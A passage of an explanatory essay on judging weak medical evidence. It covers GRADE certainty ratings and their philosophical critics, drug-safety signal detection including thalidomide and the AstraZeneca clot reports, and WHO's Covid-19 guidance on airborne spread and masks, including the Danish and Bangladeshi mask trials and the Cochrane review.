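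If studies with a low risk of bias make up an appreciable share of the evidence, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in three low-risk trials (1,288 patients) and by 4.4 days in six high-risk trials (359 patients). The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and didn't rate the evidence down. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, those given colostrum reached full feeding 4.2 days sooner in the low-risk trials and 3.5 days sooner in the high-risk trials. The reviewers kept all the trials because the risk of bias had apparently had little effect on the results.

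The direction of a bias also matters. In trials that added the drug primaquine to a malaria treatment, doctors knew who was taking it and would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. They still recorded slightly fewer adverse events in that group. The bias could only have made the drug look worse, so it was no reason to doubt its safety.

Inconsistency means the studies disagree by more than chance would explain, and indirectness means they answer a slightly different question from the one being asked. Under GRADE, a trial showing that flecainide suppresses early heartbeats could be high-certainty evidence of that effect, but reviewers would rate it down for indirectness if it were used as evidence about deaths. That would have shown that the weak step in the argument for the drugs was the inference from fewer early heartbeats to fewer deaths, although a doctor already convinced by the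 theory might have prescribed them anyway.

Imprecision means the studies leave too wide a range of possible effects, for example because they include few patients. The fifth problem, publication bias, arises when researchers or companies publish favourable results and withhold the rest. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone reading only the journals would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, whereas the FDA judged 51% of the registered trials positive.

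Reviewers usually can't see the missing trials, so they look for indirect signs, such as a set of small studies that all have industry funding, or a plot in which small studies with disappointing results are absent. But small studies can also have better results for other reasons. For example, their staff may follow the treatment plan more carefully.

### Reasons to rate up

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists three reasons to rate evidence up: a large effect, a response that grows with the dose, and confounding that would have hidden the effect. The last applies if, for example, doctors gave a drug to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the others.

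Reviewers consider raising the rating one level for a large effect, where the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels where it changes the risk more than fivefold. The odds of cot death, for example, are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for babies who sleep on their backs. This evidence is observational, so its rating starts at low, but an effect this large can raise it to moderate. A hidden difference between families could explain the whole effect only if it were at least 4.5 times as common among babies who slept on their fronts as among those who slept on their backs, and also multiplied the risk of cot death by at least 4.5, and it is hard to imagine a difference that would do both.

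A dose-response pattern is easier to misread. Several studies found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption. The real cause was smoking, which produced the pattern because people who smoked more also drank more coffee. Reviewers who had rated this evidence up would have become more confident in the false conclusion that coffee causes pancreatic cancer.

Some treatments work so obviously that nobody thinks a formal study is worthwhile. Guyatt and colleagues' examples are adrenaline for anaphylactic shock and insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

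### What Core GRADE changed

Guyatt (2025) acknowledges in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that, after 20 years of papers, GRADE's guidance had become poorly organised and partly out of date. Core GRADE, a series of seven articles in the *BMJ* in 2025, reduces that guidance to the essentials. It keeps the starting levels, the five reasons to rate down, the four levels of certainty and two of the three reasons to rate up, leaving out hidden confounding. It also drops the extra cut-offs for moderate and large effects, which users had found difficult, and concentrates on whether there is an effect and whether it matters.

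Reviewers may instead judge confounding study by study with ROBINS-I, a detailed set of questions about bias in observational studies. They then don't need the low starting level to allow for confounding. The final ratings should be the same either way, so the low starting level is a shortcut for judging each study separately.

### A rating with numbers

Corticosteroids for pneumonia show how a rating takes shape. A Cochrane review combined randomised trials and estimated that the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 52 fewer deaths to 6 fewer. The evidence starts at high. If the trials have no other problems, the rating depends on whether the interval crosses the threshold for the claim:

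| Claim about deaths per 1,000 patients | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Certainty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some reduction | No | High | The drugs reduce deaths |
| A reduction of 5 or more | No | High | The drugs have an important benefit |
| A reduction of 10 or more | Yes | Moderate | The drugs likely have an important benefit |

The data are the same in every row, but the reviewers' view of what counts as important changes, which lowers the rating by a whole level in the last row. The change in probability is much smaller. If we treat the interval as a bell curve and assume nothing else about the drugs, the probability of preventing at least 5 deaths per 1,000 is about 98%, and the probability of preventing at least 10 is about 95%.

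Reviewers rate the evidence down two levels when the interval is wide enough to include both an important benefit and an important harm. In a review of patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, a reduced dose of corticosteroids was associated with 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the standard dose, close to the 29 in the pneumonia review. But the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. The threshold for an important difference was 10 per 1,000, so the evidence drops from high to low certainty, and reviewers can write only that the reduced dose may save lives.

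Reviewers scrutinise very large effects more closely, because such effects are unusual in randomised trials and often fail to replicate. They compare the number of patients with the number a single trial would need to detect a modest effect. If there are too few patients, they consider rating down the evidence even when the confidence interval crosses no threshold.

CAST would fail that check. In its preliminary results, the death rate was about 60% lower on placebo than on the drugs. The standard formula requires more than 14,000 patients to detect a 25% relative difference from a death rate of 3%, and this comparison had 1,455. A reviewer who followed the rule strictly could reduce the certainty to moderate and conclude that the drugs "likely" increase deaths. That conclusion should still have been more than enough for a doctor to stop prescribing them.

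### Certainty and the strength of a recommendation

GRADE panels therefore decide how strongly to recommend something separately from how certain the evidence is. *Going from evidence to recommendations* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) defines the strength of a recommendation as how confident we are that the desirable effects outweigh the undesirable ones. A strong recommendation implies that all or almost all patients would make the same choice if they knew the facts. A weak recommendation, also called conditional, implies that their choices would differ. Even excellent evidence may support only a weak recommendation, for example when a cancer drug is certain both to lengthen life and to cause severe side effects.

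The opposite combination, a strong recommendation on weak evidence, is more controversial. Low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation in all but special circumstances, according to Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for software that guideline panels use, sets out five exceptions:

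1. A treatment may save lives in a life-threatening situation. The panel can strongly recommend it.
2. A treatment's benefit is uncertain, but its harm or high cost is well established. The panel can strongly advise against it.
3. Two treatments may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper. The panel can strongly recommend that one.
4. Two treatments clearly work equally well, and one may be more harmful or costly. The panel can strongly advise against that one.
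5. A treatment may cause a catastrophe. The panel can strongly advise against it.

In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. In the last two, weak evidence of harm can justify firm action, as it can under the decision threshold. If a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as losing the treatment's benefit, avoiding the treatment is the better choice once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

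But the panel can't use a GRADE rating to determine whether the probability is above 2%. "Low certainty" means that the estimate may be far from the true value, and the label can apply equally to a danger that experts would put at 1% or at 40%. The panel has to estimate the probability some other way or argue without an estimate.

*Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?* (Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic, 2021) criticises panels that make such recommendations too freely. The World Health Organization's record supports this concern. In 33 of its guidelines, panels made 160 strong recommendations on evidence they had rated as low or very low certainty. Only 25 of these fitted one of the five exceptions, and 73 should have been conditional. Another 29 were statements of good practice, and in the remaining 33 the panels had underrated the evidence.

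### How reliable are the ratings?

Two careful reviewers can disagree before they reach the final rating. Studies have found low agreement between people using RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for judging bias in trials. They have also found that teams often misunderstand the questions in ROBINS-I, a tool for judging bias in non-randomized studies, and apply it incorrectly.

Reviewers who agree about a study's faults may still disagree about how many put it at high risk of bias. Two reviews of cohort studies used versions of the same tool but set different cut-offs. One, on eating meat, classed a study as high-risk if it had two or more faults, while the other, on antipsychotic drugs and fractures, required three. A study with two faults would therefore count as high-risk in the first review and low-risk in the second. Guyatt and colleagues think a cut-off of one or two faults is reasonable,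 but they write that we "are unlikely ever to know" how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

Small disagreements also accumulate. If two reviewers agree 90% of the time on each of the five reasons to rate down, and these agreements are independent, they agree on all five only 59% of the time. When they disagree, their differences may cancel out, so that they reach the same final rating for different reasons.

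Even if reviewers agreed, their ratings could be wrong. A more demanding test is to check how much later studies changed the estimates that reviewers had rated. If the ratings work, the high-certainty estimates should have changed least. This test could still miss an error that all the studies share. New studies of coffee drinkers that ignored smoking, for example, would have kept finding the same link with cancer, so the estimate would have looked stable while being wrong.

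### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga opposes evidence hierarchies altogether. According to Jerkert, Stegenga thinks the most plausible way to read them is that a study of a higher type is always more reliable, other things being equal. Jerkert replies that other things rarely are equal. For example, trials usually have strict rules about who can take part, and observational studies usually don't. Jerkert thinks GRADE makes more sense if it is read as saying that trials are typically stronger, not always, which allows a good observational study to rank above a poor trial.

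Study type still has a large influence on a GRADE rating, though GRADE is not a strict ranking. If excellent observational studies find that a treatment raises a risk by 80%, with no dose-response pattern, the evidence stays at low certainty under Core GRADE because the effect is too small to earn a higher rating. Trials with one serious fault end up at moderate. This is hard to reconcile with Cochrane's finding that the results of the two kinds of study differ by only about 8% on average, though that average conceals larger errors in both directions. Core GRADE also tells reviewers to turn to observational studies only if there are no trials, or if the trials give low or very low certainty.

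Blunt thinks GRADE survives most earlier philosophical criticism, including the complaint that it treats every trial as superior. But he objects that it directs attention to the average effect and away from differences between patients. Suppose one painkiller reduces everybody's pain by two points, while another reduces it by four points in half the patients and does nothing for the rest. Both drugs have the same average effect, and equally good trials of them would earn the same rating. But a patient could try the second drug for a week and might get twice the relief the first would give. Blunt argues that doctors can treat patients better if they look into such differences and their causes.

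Reviewers can partly meet this objection by giving separate estimates for different groups of patients. Core GRADE tells them to do so when the difference between groups is large and credible. However, they can do this only if someone already suspects which patients respond differently and the trials recorded the relevant facts. Perhaps nobody knows in advance who will benefit from the second painkiller.

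Critics also say that GRADE hides judgement behind an official-looking label. Reviewers decide what difference is important, how many faults make a study high-risk and whether to rate down once or twice, but a doctor may see only the word "moderate". The GRADE Working Group answered in 2004 that every system needs judgement and that the aim should be to make it transparent. The pneumonia example supports this defence. A reader who sees that the reviewers set the threshold at 10 deaths per 1,000, and who thinks 5 would be enough, can change the rating without redoing the review, which the 1979 levels didn't allow. A reader who sees only the final rating can't do this, so the defence holds only as far as the reasons are reported with the rating.

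GRADE is less useful when nobody has yet estimated an effect. Suppose three doctors each report that a patient collapsed soon after taking a new drug. Reviewers would rate this evidence very low, because there is no comparison group and other things can also cause a collapse. They would normally conclude that they are very uncertain whether the drug is to blame. They would reach the same conclusion from three reports of a mild headache, so the rating doesn't help in deciding whether to investigate the collapses or the headaches first.

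## Drug safety reports: acting on the weakest evidence

Drug regulators often receive reports like those of the three collapses, and they start investigating before anyone has estimated an effect. Their system grew out of the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned the company that the drug might be causing severe limb defects in babies. The company withdrew it within two weeks. In December the *Lancet* printed a short letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies normally had abnormalities, but that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities. By the usual estimate, the drug harmed more than 10,000 babies.

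The two doctors had no trial data, and nobody could ethically have run a trial. Their evidence was persuasive because such defects are otherwise very rare in babies.

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected drug reactions, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from different countries in 1968. These reports are called spontaneous because they depend on someone choosing to send them. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now invites them from anybody and tells people they needn't be sure the medicine caused the reaction.

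### From a report to a signal

Staff first code each report by translating the sender's words into standard medical terms. The choice of term affects what a later search will find. By 22 February 2021, for example, the MHRA had 5 reports of immune thrombocytopenia (a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form) after the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine. A search for that term alone would have missed 12 reports of thrombocytopenia, 3 of a reduced platelet count and 32 of small bleeds under the skin, which can be a sign of the same problem.

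A computer then screens the database for drugs that people link to a particular harm unusually often. The *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* paper notes that the MHRA uses the proportional reporting ratio for this. The ratio compares the share of one drug's reports that name the harm with the share for all other drugs:

| | Reports naming the harm | All reports | Share |
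|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 200 | 50,000 | 0.4% |

Here the ratio is 4% divided by 0.4%, or 10. If the drug were like the others, we would expect only 2 of its 500 reports to list the harm.

*The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression* lists the usual criteria for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the drug and the harm were unrelated, and chance alone produces a value of 4 or more about one time in 20. In the example, the value is about 140.

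Even strict criteria produce false alarms in a large database. With 1,000 drugs and 100 possible harms, reviewers have 100,000 pairs to check, so if one pair in 1,000 met the criteria by chance, they would still have 100 false signals. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which screened Japanese reports on antibiotics, therefore added a correction for the number of comparisons.

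The database doesn't count the people who took the drug without harm, so a ratio of 10 doesn't mean that the drug makes the harm ten times as likely. If doctors reported every case, 20 cases would be a risk of 1 in 500 among 10,000 users and 1 in 500,000 among 10 million users, but the ratio could be 10 either way.

Doctors don't report every case. Some forget, some have no time and some doubt that the drug was responsible. Publicity can prompt them to report more. If a news story led them to report 20 more old cases, the ratio in the example would rise from 10 to 19, even though the drug had harmed nobody new. Reports of other side effects can also hide a real signal. If doctors also sent in 2,500 reports of an itchy rash from the same drug, only 20 of 3,000 reports would be about the more serious harm, and the ratio would be 1.7, too low for a signal.

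Clinical reviewers therefore read the individual reports. They check whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could explain the symptoms, and whether the patient recovered after stopping the treatment. If they still suspect the drug, the regulator can keep monitoring it, warn doctors and patients, restrict who gets it, or withdraw it. Meanwhile, researchers can begin a study to test the link.

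### The evidence behind 462 withdrawals

Regulators have often gone all the way to withdrawal on this kind of evidence. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified drugs that regulators or manufacturers had taken off the market, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. They used the Oxford centre's levels to grade the best evidence available before each withdrawal:

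| Best evidence before the withdrawal | Products |
|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 6 (1%) |
| Randomised trials | 27 (6%) |
| Non-randomised studies | 43 (9%) |
| Case reports | 330 (71%) |
| Mechanistic reasoning | 56 (12%) |

The bottom two levels account for 84% of the withdrawals, and a rule requiring at least a non-randomised study would have excluded the evidence behind all of these. But case reports have become less dominant. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, though the last group has only 26 drugs.

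We can't tell from these figures how many withdrawals were right. The review covers only withdrawn drugs, so it doesn't count the alarming reports that came to nothing, and a harmless drug withdrawn on poor evidence would appear in the table as another success for case reports. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. Regulators elsewhere may have judged the same evidence differently, or companies may never have sold the drug there.

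Case reports usually did not bring quick action either. The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. First reports have been appearing sooner after a drug's launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that withdrawals did not follow these earlier reports any faster. They suggest that regulators had trouble deciding whether the drug had caused the reaction, and recommend starting formal studies sooner, with the option of suspending or restricting the drug in the meantime.

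### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

On 7 March 2021, news broke that Austria had suspended a batch of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after several people developed blood clots, according to *Association of cerebral venous thrombosis with recent COVID-19 vaccination*. By 10 March, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) knew of 30 such cases among about 5 million vaccinated people, which was no higher than the normal rate, as the agency said. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* reports that 17 EU countries had still suspended the vaccine by 16 March. Britain kept vaccinating. Its regulator, the MHRA, pointed out that blood clots are fairly common and that nobody had confirmed the vaccine was causing these.

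The total number of clots was the wrong figure to watch. EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), published on 18 March, reports fewer clots overall than expected in the general population, but more than expected of two rare kinds, especially among younger people. One was a clot in the veins that drain the brain. Among vaccinated people under 50, the agency would have expected 1.35 such cases within 14 days of the injection, and it had 12.

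If the expected number of cases was 1.35, the probability of 12 or more by chance was less than one in ten million. But that estimate was uncertain, because the agency said the normal rate of such rare events was difficult to estimate. If the true figure was five times as high, 12 or more cases would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, doctors had probably not reported every case, so the actual number of cases was probably higher.

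The EMA concluded that a causal link was possible but not proven. It kept the vaccine in use, warned doctors and patients about the symptoms, and called for more studies. Most of the countries that had paused its use resumed it the following week.

By 31 March the MHRA had 79 reports of clots combined with low platelets after 20.2 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, or about 4 per million. Nineteen of these patients had died. The agency had two such reports for the Pfizer vaccine, after about 11 million first doses, so the rate for AstraZeneca was about 20 times as high. Comparing the two rates gives better evidence than the AstraZeneca count alone, because people reported problems with both vaccines through the same system. The comparison still isn't fair, since the two vaccines may have gone to people of different ages and the press had been writing mainly about AstraZeneca's.

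According to an MHRA paper from the same day, nobody knew how often this combination occurred in people who had not had a Covid-19 vaccine, and the evidence did not confirm a mechanism. Britain still restricted the vaccine's use a week later. The British Pharmacological Society's *MHRA issues new advice regarding Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* reports that Britain's vaccination advisers said people aged 18 to 29 would get an alternative. By 18 May, 15 countries in the European Economic Area had limited the vaccine to older people and two had stopped using it.

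The estimated risk rose as more reports came in. *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination* gives the British figure at the end of September as 421 reports, or 15.1 per million first or unknown doses, nearly four times the estimate in the spring. Doctors in Norway had already found a much higher rate. *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia Causing a Severe Form of Cerebral Venous* reports six cases among 132,488 people vaccinated by 11 March, about 45 per million. With so few cases the estimate is uncertain, but the rate was probably at least 17 per million. Age may explain part of the gap, because Britain vaccinated its oldest people first, whereas two-thirds of the vaccinated Norwegians were between 30 and 59.

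Another problem with counts like these is that once doctors have heard of a disorder, they look harder for it in vaccinated patients. *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* therefore examined the period before anyone had recognised the disorder. *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 with major venous, arterial* used the health records of 46 million adults in England, which show illnesses before and after vaccination whether or not anyone sent in a report.

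Laboratory work explained part of the missing mechanism. *Coagulopathies after Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 May Be Derived from a Combined Effect* describes tests on 28 patients who had fallen ill after the vaccine. All 28 had antibodies against a protein that platelets release. Doctors knew of a similar reaction to heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but these patients' blood reacted without it. Mechanistic reasoning worked better here than it had with the heart-rhythm drugs because the researchers were explaining an illness doctors had already seen rather than predicting one.

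### What the pauses cost

Many experts feared that the suspensions would put people off vaccination. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared changes in uptake between 19 European countries that briefly paused the vaccine and 9 that did not, allowing for differences in supply. Uptake of a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower after a pause, and uptake of both doses was 1.49 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

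This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the pauses were harmless. The reported P value for first doses implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so a substantial loss could have gone undetected. News of the pauses also reached people in countries that didn't pause, which would make the two groups look more alike. And the study left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed, so it covers only short pauses.

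Other evidence points to some damage. In a mid-March poll of seven countries, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier surveys. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites research showing that Italians switched to the Pfizer vaccine. Poorer countries had less choice. The AstraZeneca vaccine was central to COVAX, the programme that supplied many of them. Axios' *EU regulator finds "possible" link between AstraZeneca vaccine and rare blood clots* (2021) reports that some African countries delayed vaccinations because of concerns in Europe.

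A rough calculation suggests that delay increased the risk of death for most adults. By late January 2021 the countries that later paused had averaged about 770 Covid deaths per million people, or about 16 per million per week of the pandemic. The British reports amounted to about one death from clots per million doses. Even at September's higher clot rate, with the same proportion of patients dying, there would have been fewer than four. A week without protection could therefore have been more dangerous than the vaccine for a person at average risk. But most Covid deaths were among the old and the clots seemed to affect mainly younger people, so the vaccine could easily have been the greater risk for a healthy 25-year-old. Unlike a general pause, an age restriction takes account of that difference.

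A pause also doesn't prevent any clots if everyone gets the same vaccine a week later. It helps only if regulators use the time to learn something, such as which patients are at risk or how to treat the clots. Britain issued warnings and then an age restriction without pausing, although it could draw on cases from countries that had paused. I think the suspensions are hard to defend for older people, but much easier to defend for younger people.

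### Reports need someone to check them

Regulators could find the pattern in 2021 because they had kept reports that proved nothing individually. The first Norwegian patient died before anyone had recognised the disorder, and doctors diagnosed it only afterwards. If they had kept no record of an illness they couldn't explain, they would have lost one of only six cases.

Regulators could also act early, on less evidence, because most of their first steps were easy to undo. In Jain and Lorgelly's study, 19 countries paused and all of them resumed. But reversing a decision doesn't necessarily restore public trust, so even a temporary measure needs some evidence.

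Collecting reports is of little use unless someone has the job of checking them, and the same applies to incident reports from AI companies. The EMA's safety committee had that job in Europe. In Britain, an expert group on how to monitor Covid-19 vaccines was in place by 28 May 2020, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), more than six months before the country's first vaccinations. Many countries have nothing comparable. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a World Health Organization finding that only 4% of African nations had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. Their own review found that African countries withdrew fewer harmful drugs than countries on other continents, and often took longer to do so than those in Europe or North America.

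## Masks and hydroxychloroquine in the Covid-19 pandemic

In March 2020 health agencies had to choose treatments and precautions for a new disease before anyone could finish a trial, and two of them made what now look like opposite mistakes. On 28 March the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, against Covid-19 (*FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*). The evidence was weak, and large trials later found that the drug did not help hospital patients. On 29 March the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that the virus spread mainly through droplets and contact. Some evidence already suggested that it also spread through the air, but WHO did not say so plainly until December 2021.

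### The dispute over airborne spread

WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) divided particles from infected people into two sizes. Droplets, which were larger than 5 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), could infect someone within a metre. Particles smaller than 5 micrometres could stay in the air for a long time and travel further. WHO thought the virus might spread through these smaller particles during certain medical procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe.

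This division does not fit the physics well. By Stokes' law, the standard formula for how fast small particles sink, a drop of water 10 micrometres across takes about eight minutes to fall 1.5 metres in still air, and a 5-micrometre drop takes about half an hour. Some of the particles that WHO called droplets could therefore float across a room, especially since drops shrink as they dry. But a floating particle is dangerous only if it carries enough live virus to infect someone, and that can't be calculated from Stokes' law.

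WHO had some evidence for its view. An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission, and some hospitals had found no trace of the virus in air samples. In one laboratory experiment the virus had lasted in the air for up to three hours, but WHO objected that the researchers had used a high-powered machine that did not resemble a cough. The objection was fair, but the experiment was useful mainly for showing how long the virus could last in the air, however it got there.

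The Chinese figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If investigators look mainly at close contacts, they will mainly find close-range infections, whether or not the virus also crosses rooms. Greenhalgh (2021), in *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, compares this with London's cholera outbreak of 1854. The official inquiry examined smells, ventilation and the cleanliness of houses, but did not ask which water pump the victims had used. It found no reason to adopt John Snow's belief that the water was to blame.

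Outbreaks also pointed to airborne spread. After a choir performed Bach's *St John Passion* in Amsterdam in March 2020, 102 of its 130 members developed symptoms. Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, argues that droplets alone can't explain this. Close-range infection may explain some of the cases, since singers stand close together, but it seems unlikely to explain nearly four-fifths of the choir falling ill.

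By June, WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) was calling for "high quality research including randomized trials" to fill gaps in knowledge about airborne spread. Trials are an awkward way to study airborne spread. They can test whether a precaution reduces infections, for example by putting air filters in some schools and not others, but a disappointing result might only mean that the filters were too weak. Laboratory work and outbreak investigations can show more directly how a virus travels.

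On 6 July 2020 researchers publicly urged health authorities to recognise airborne spread, and WHO promised new guidance the next day, according to Scientific American's *Coronavirus News Roundup* (2020). More than 200 scientists had signed the appeal. The news site BGR reported that WHO acknowledged the risk of airborne spread but called the data "emerging evidence" that needed more study. In its new guidance, published on 9 July, WHO accepted that airborne spread could happen in certain conditions but continued to stress droplets. A few weeks later, members of a WHO committee wrote that the virus did not spread through the air "to any significant extent". Greenhalgh accuses them of confusing a lack of evidence for airborne spread with evidence against it.

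On 23 December 2021, nearly 21 months after the March 2020 guidance, WHO quietly edited a web page and finally used the word "airborne". Lewis (2022), in *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, reports that the new text described infection at short range and over longer distances in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms.

### WHO's advice on masks

According to Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, WHO also declined to recommend masks for the general public until June 2020. It cited the lack of randomised trials in the community and the danger that masks would make people feel safe and take fewer precautions. Greenhalgh dates WHO's recommendation of more extensive public use to December 2020.

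WHO's second reason, that masks might make people careless, was mechanistic reasoning. WHO asked for trials of whether masks worked, but it took the risk of carelessness seriously without trial evidence. When Abaluck and colleagues later measured physical distancing in Bangladesh, people in the villages where they had promoted masks kept their distance slightly more often than people elsewhere (29.2% against 24.1%).

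WHO required less evidence for masking health workers. Its June guidance advised those in clinical areas to wear masks throughout their shifts wherever the virus was spreading, though WHO knew of no study that had evaluated the practice. It said that the wish to protect staff and patients might outweigh the discomfort and the lack of evidence. WHO could have used the same argument to recommend masks for bus passengers in March, although masks for the public might then have left fewer for hospitals.

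### The Danish trial

Danish researchers ran the first randomised trial of masks against Covid-19 in April and May 2020. They assigned 6,024 adults either to a group advised to wear masks or to a control group, and compared infections after a month (*Face masks and COVID-19*). *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence* reports that the odds of infection were 18% lower in the mask group (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23).

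The interval includes 1, so the trial did not find a statistically significant effect, but it also includes a 46% reduction in the odds of infection. A trial provides evidence of no effect only if its interval is narrow enough to exclude every effect that would matter. This interval was far too wide for that, so the trial did not prove that masks don't work, though some people took it as proof.

If we treat the Danish trial's confidence interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we can calculate likelihood ratios for its result. The result was about 1.5 times as likely if masks cut the odds of infection by 20% as if they did nothing, which is very weak evidence for a modest benefit. It was about ten times as likely if masks did nothing as if they halved the odds, which is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit.

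Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, calls the DANMASK-19 trial well-powered, while Greenhalgh says it was too small by a factor of about ten. The trial was large enough to cast doubt on a halving of infection risk, but much too small to detect a reduction of 10% or 20%. The researchers would have needed about 100,000 people, some 17 times as many as they had, to get a margin of error of about 10% either way.

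Greenhalgh also objects that the antibody test took more than two weeks to detect an infection, a serious problem in a one-month trial, and that the trial measured only whether masks protected their wearers. Masks may do more to stop infected people from spreading the virus, but a trial that assigns masks to individuals can't easily measure this because most of the people who benefit aren't in the trial.

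### The Bangladesh trial

Abaluck and colleagues dealt with that last problem by assigning whole villages. They enrolled 342,183 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. In half of the villages they gave out free masks, asked local leaders to wear them, and had staff stop people without masks in public places and remind them to put one on. In these villages, 42.3% of people wore masks properly, compared with 13.3% in the others.

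The main outcome was the share of people who had both Covid-like symptoms and antibodies to the virus, which was 0.76% in the control villages and 0.68% in the mask villages. After adjustment, the ratio of the mask villages' rate to the control villages' rate was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.00. The reduction was 11% in villages that received surgical masks and 6% in villages that received cloth masks, though the cloth result could easily have been due to chance. Among people aged 60 or over in the surgical-mask villages, the reduction was 35%.

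The trial raised mask-wearing by only 29 percentage points, so these figures don't measure the effect of universal mask-wearing. If the effect is proportional to the number of wearers, going from no masks to universal mask-wearing would cut infections by about a third, with an interval of about 2% to 64%. A one-third reduction also lies within the Danish trial's interval, so the two trials don't contradict each other, even though people often cite them on opposite sides.

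Abaluck and colleagues overstate their result when they claim "clear evidence" that surgical masks reduce infections. The confidence interval for surgical masks only just excludes no effect. When they randomly swapped the mask and control labels within pairs of villages, about 7% of the swaps produced an overall effect at least as large as the real one. Everybody in the mask villages also knew about the campaign, and only people who had reported symptoms gave blood. If the campaign made villagers less willing to mention a cough, it would have lowered the number of confirmed infections without preventing any.

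A further problem, raised in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, is that the staff who recruited households knew which villages would get masks. The number of people reporting symptoms was 4% lower in the mask villages, but the rate was 11% lower because those villages had about 8% more participants. If the offer of masks attracted extra people who were healthier than average, it would have lowered the infection rate even if the masks did nothing. Abaluck and colleagues found more 18- to 30-year-olds in the mask villages, perhaps because families passed off teenagers as adults to get more masks, but they report that leaving out this age group did not change the result.

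### The Cochrane review

In January 2023 Cochrane published an update of its review of masks, handwashing and other physical measures. Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023), in *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, used an admission rule: they considered only randomised trials. They combined the Danish and Bangladeshi results with older trials, most of which were about influenza:

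| Outcome, medical masks against no masks | Participants | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Illness resembling influenza or Covid-19 | 276,917 | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) |
| Laboratory-confirmed influenza or Covid-19 | 13,919 | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) |

The reviewers rated both results as moderate certainty and wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". Later in the abstract, they wrote that the effects of masks were uncertain. Commentators who opposed masks quoted the first statement, and Cochrane defended the second.

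The second row hardly justifies the word "probably". Among people without masks, about 40 in 1,000 caught a confirmed infection. The interval for people with masks runs from 29 to 57 per 1,000, so masks might have prevented 11 infections per 1,000 people or caused 17. Jefferson and colleagues lowered the certainty rating by one level for this imprecision. Reviewers who follow the newer Core GRADE rules and think a difference of 10 per 1,000 matters would lower it by two levels and write that masks "may" make little or no difference.

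In March 2023 Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded to the headlines with a *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023). She called the claim that "masks don't work" an inaccurate and misleading interpretation. The review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, she wrote, and the results were inconclusive. It could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk, because many people in the trials did not wear the masks they were given. She apologised for the wording of the review's summary and said that Cochrane was trying to agree a change with its authors. Cochrane dropped that plan in June 2024 and the original wording stayed.

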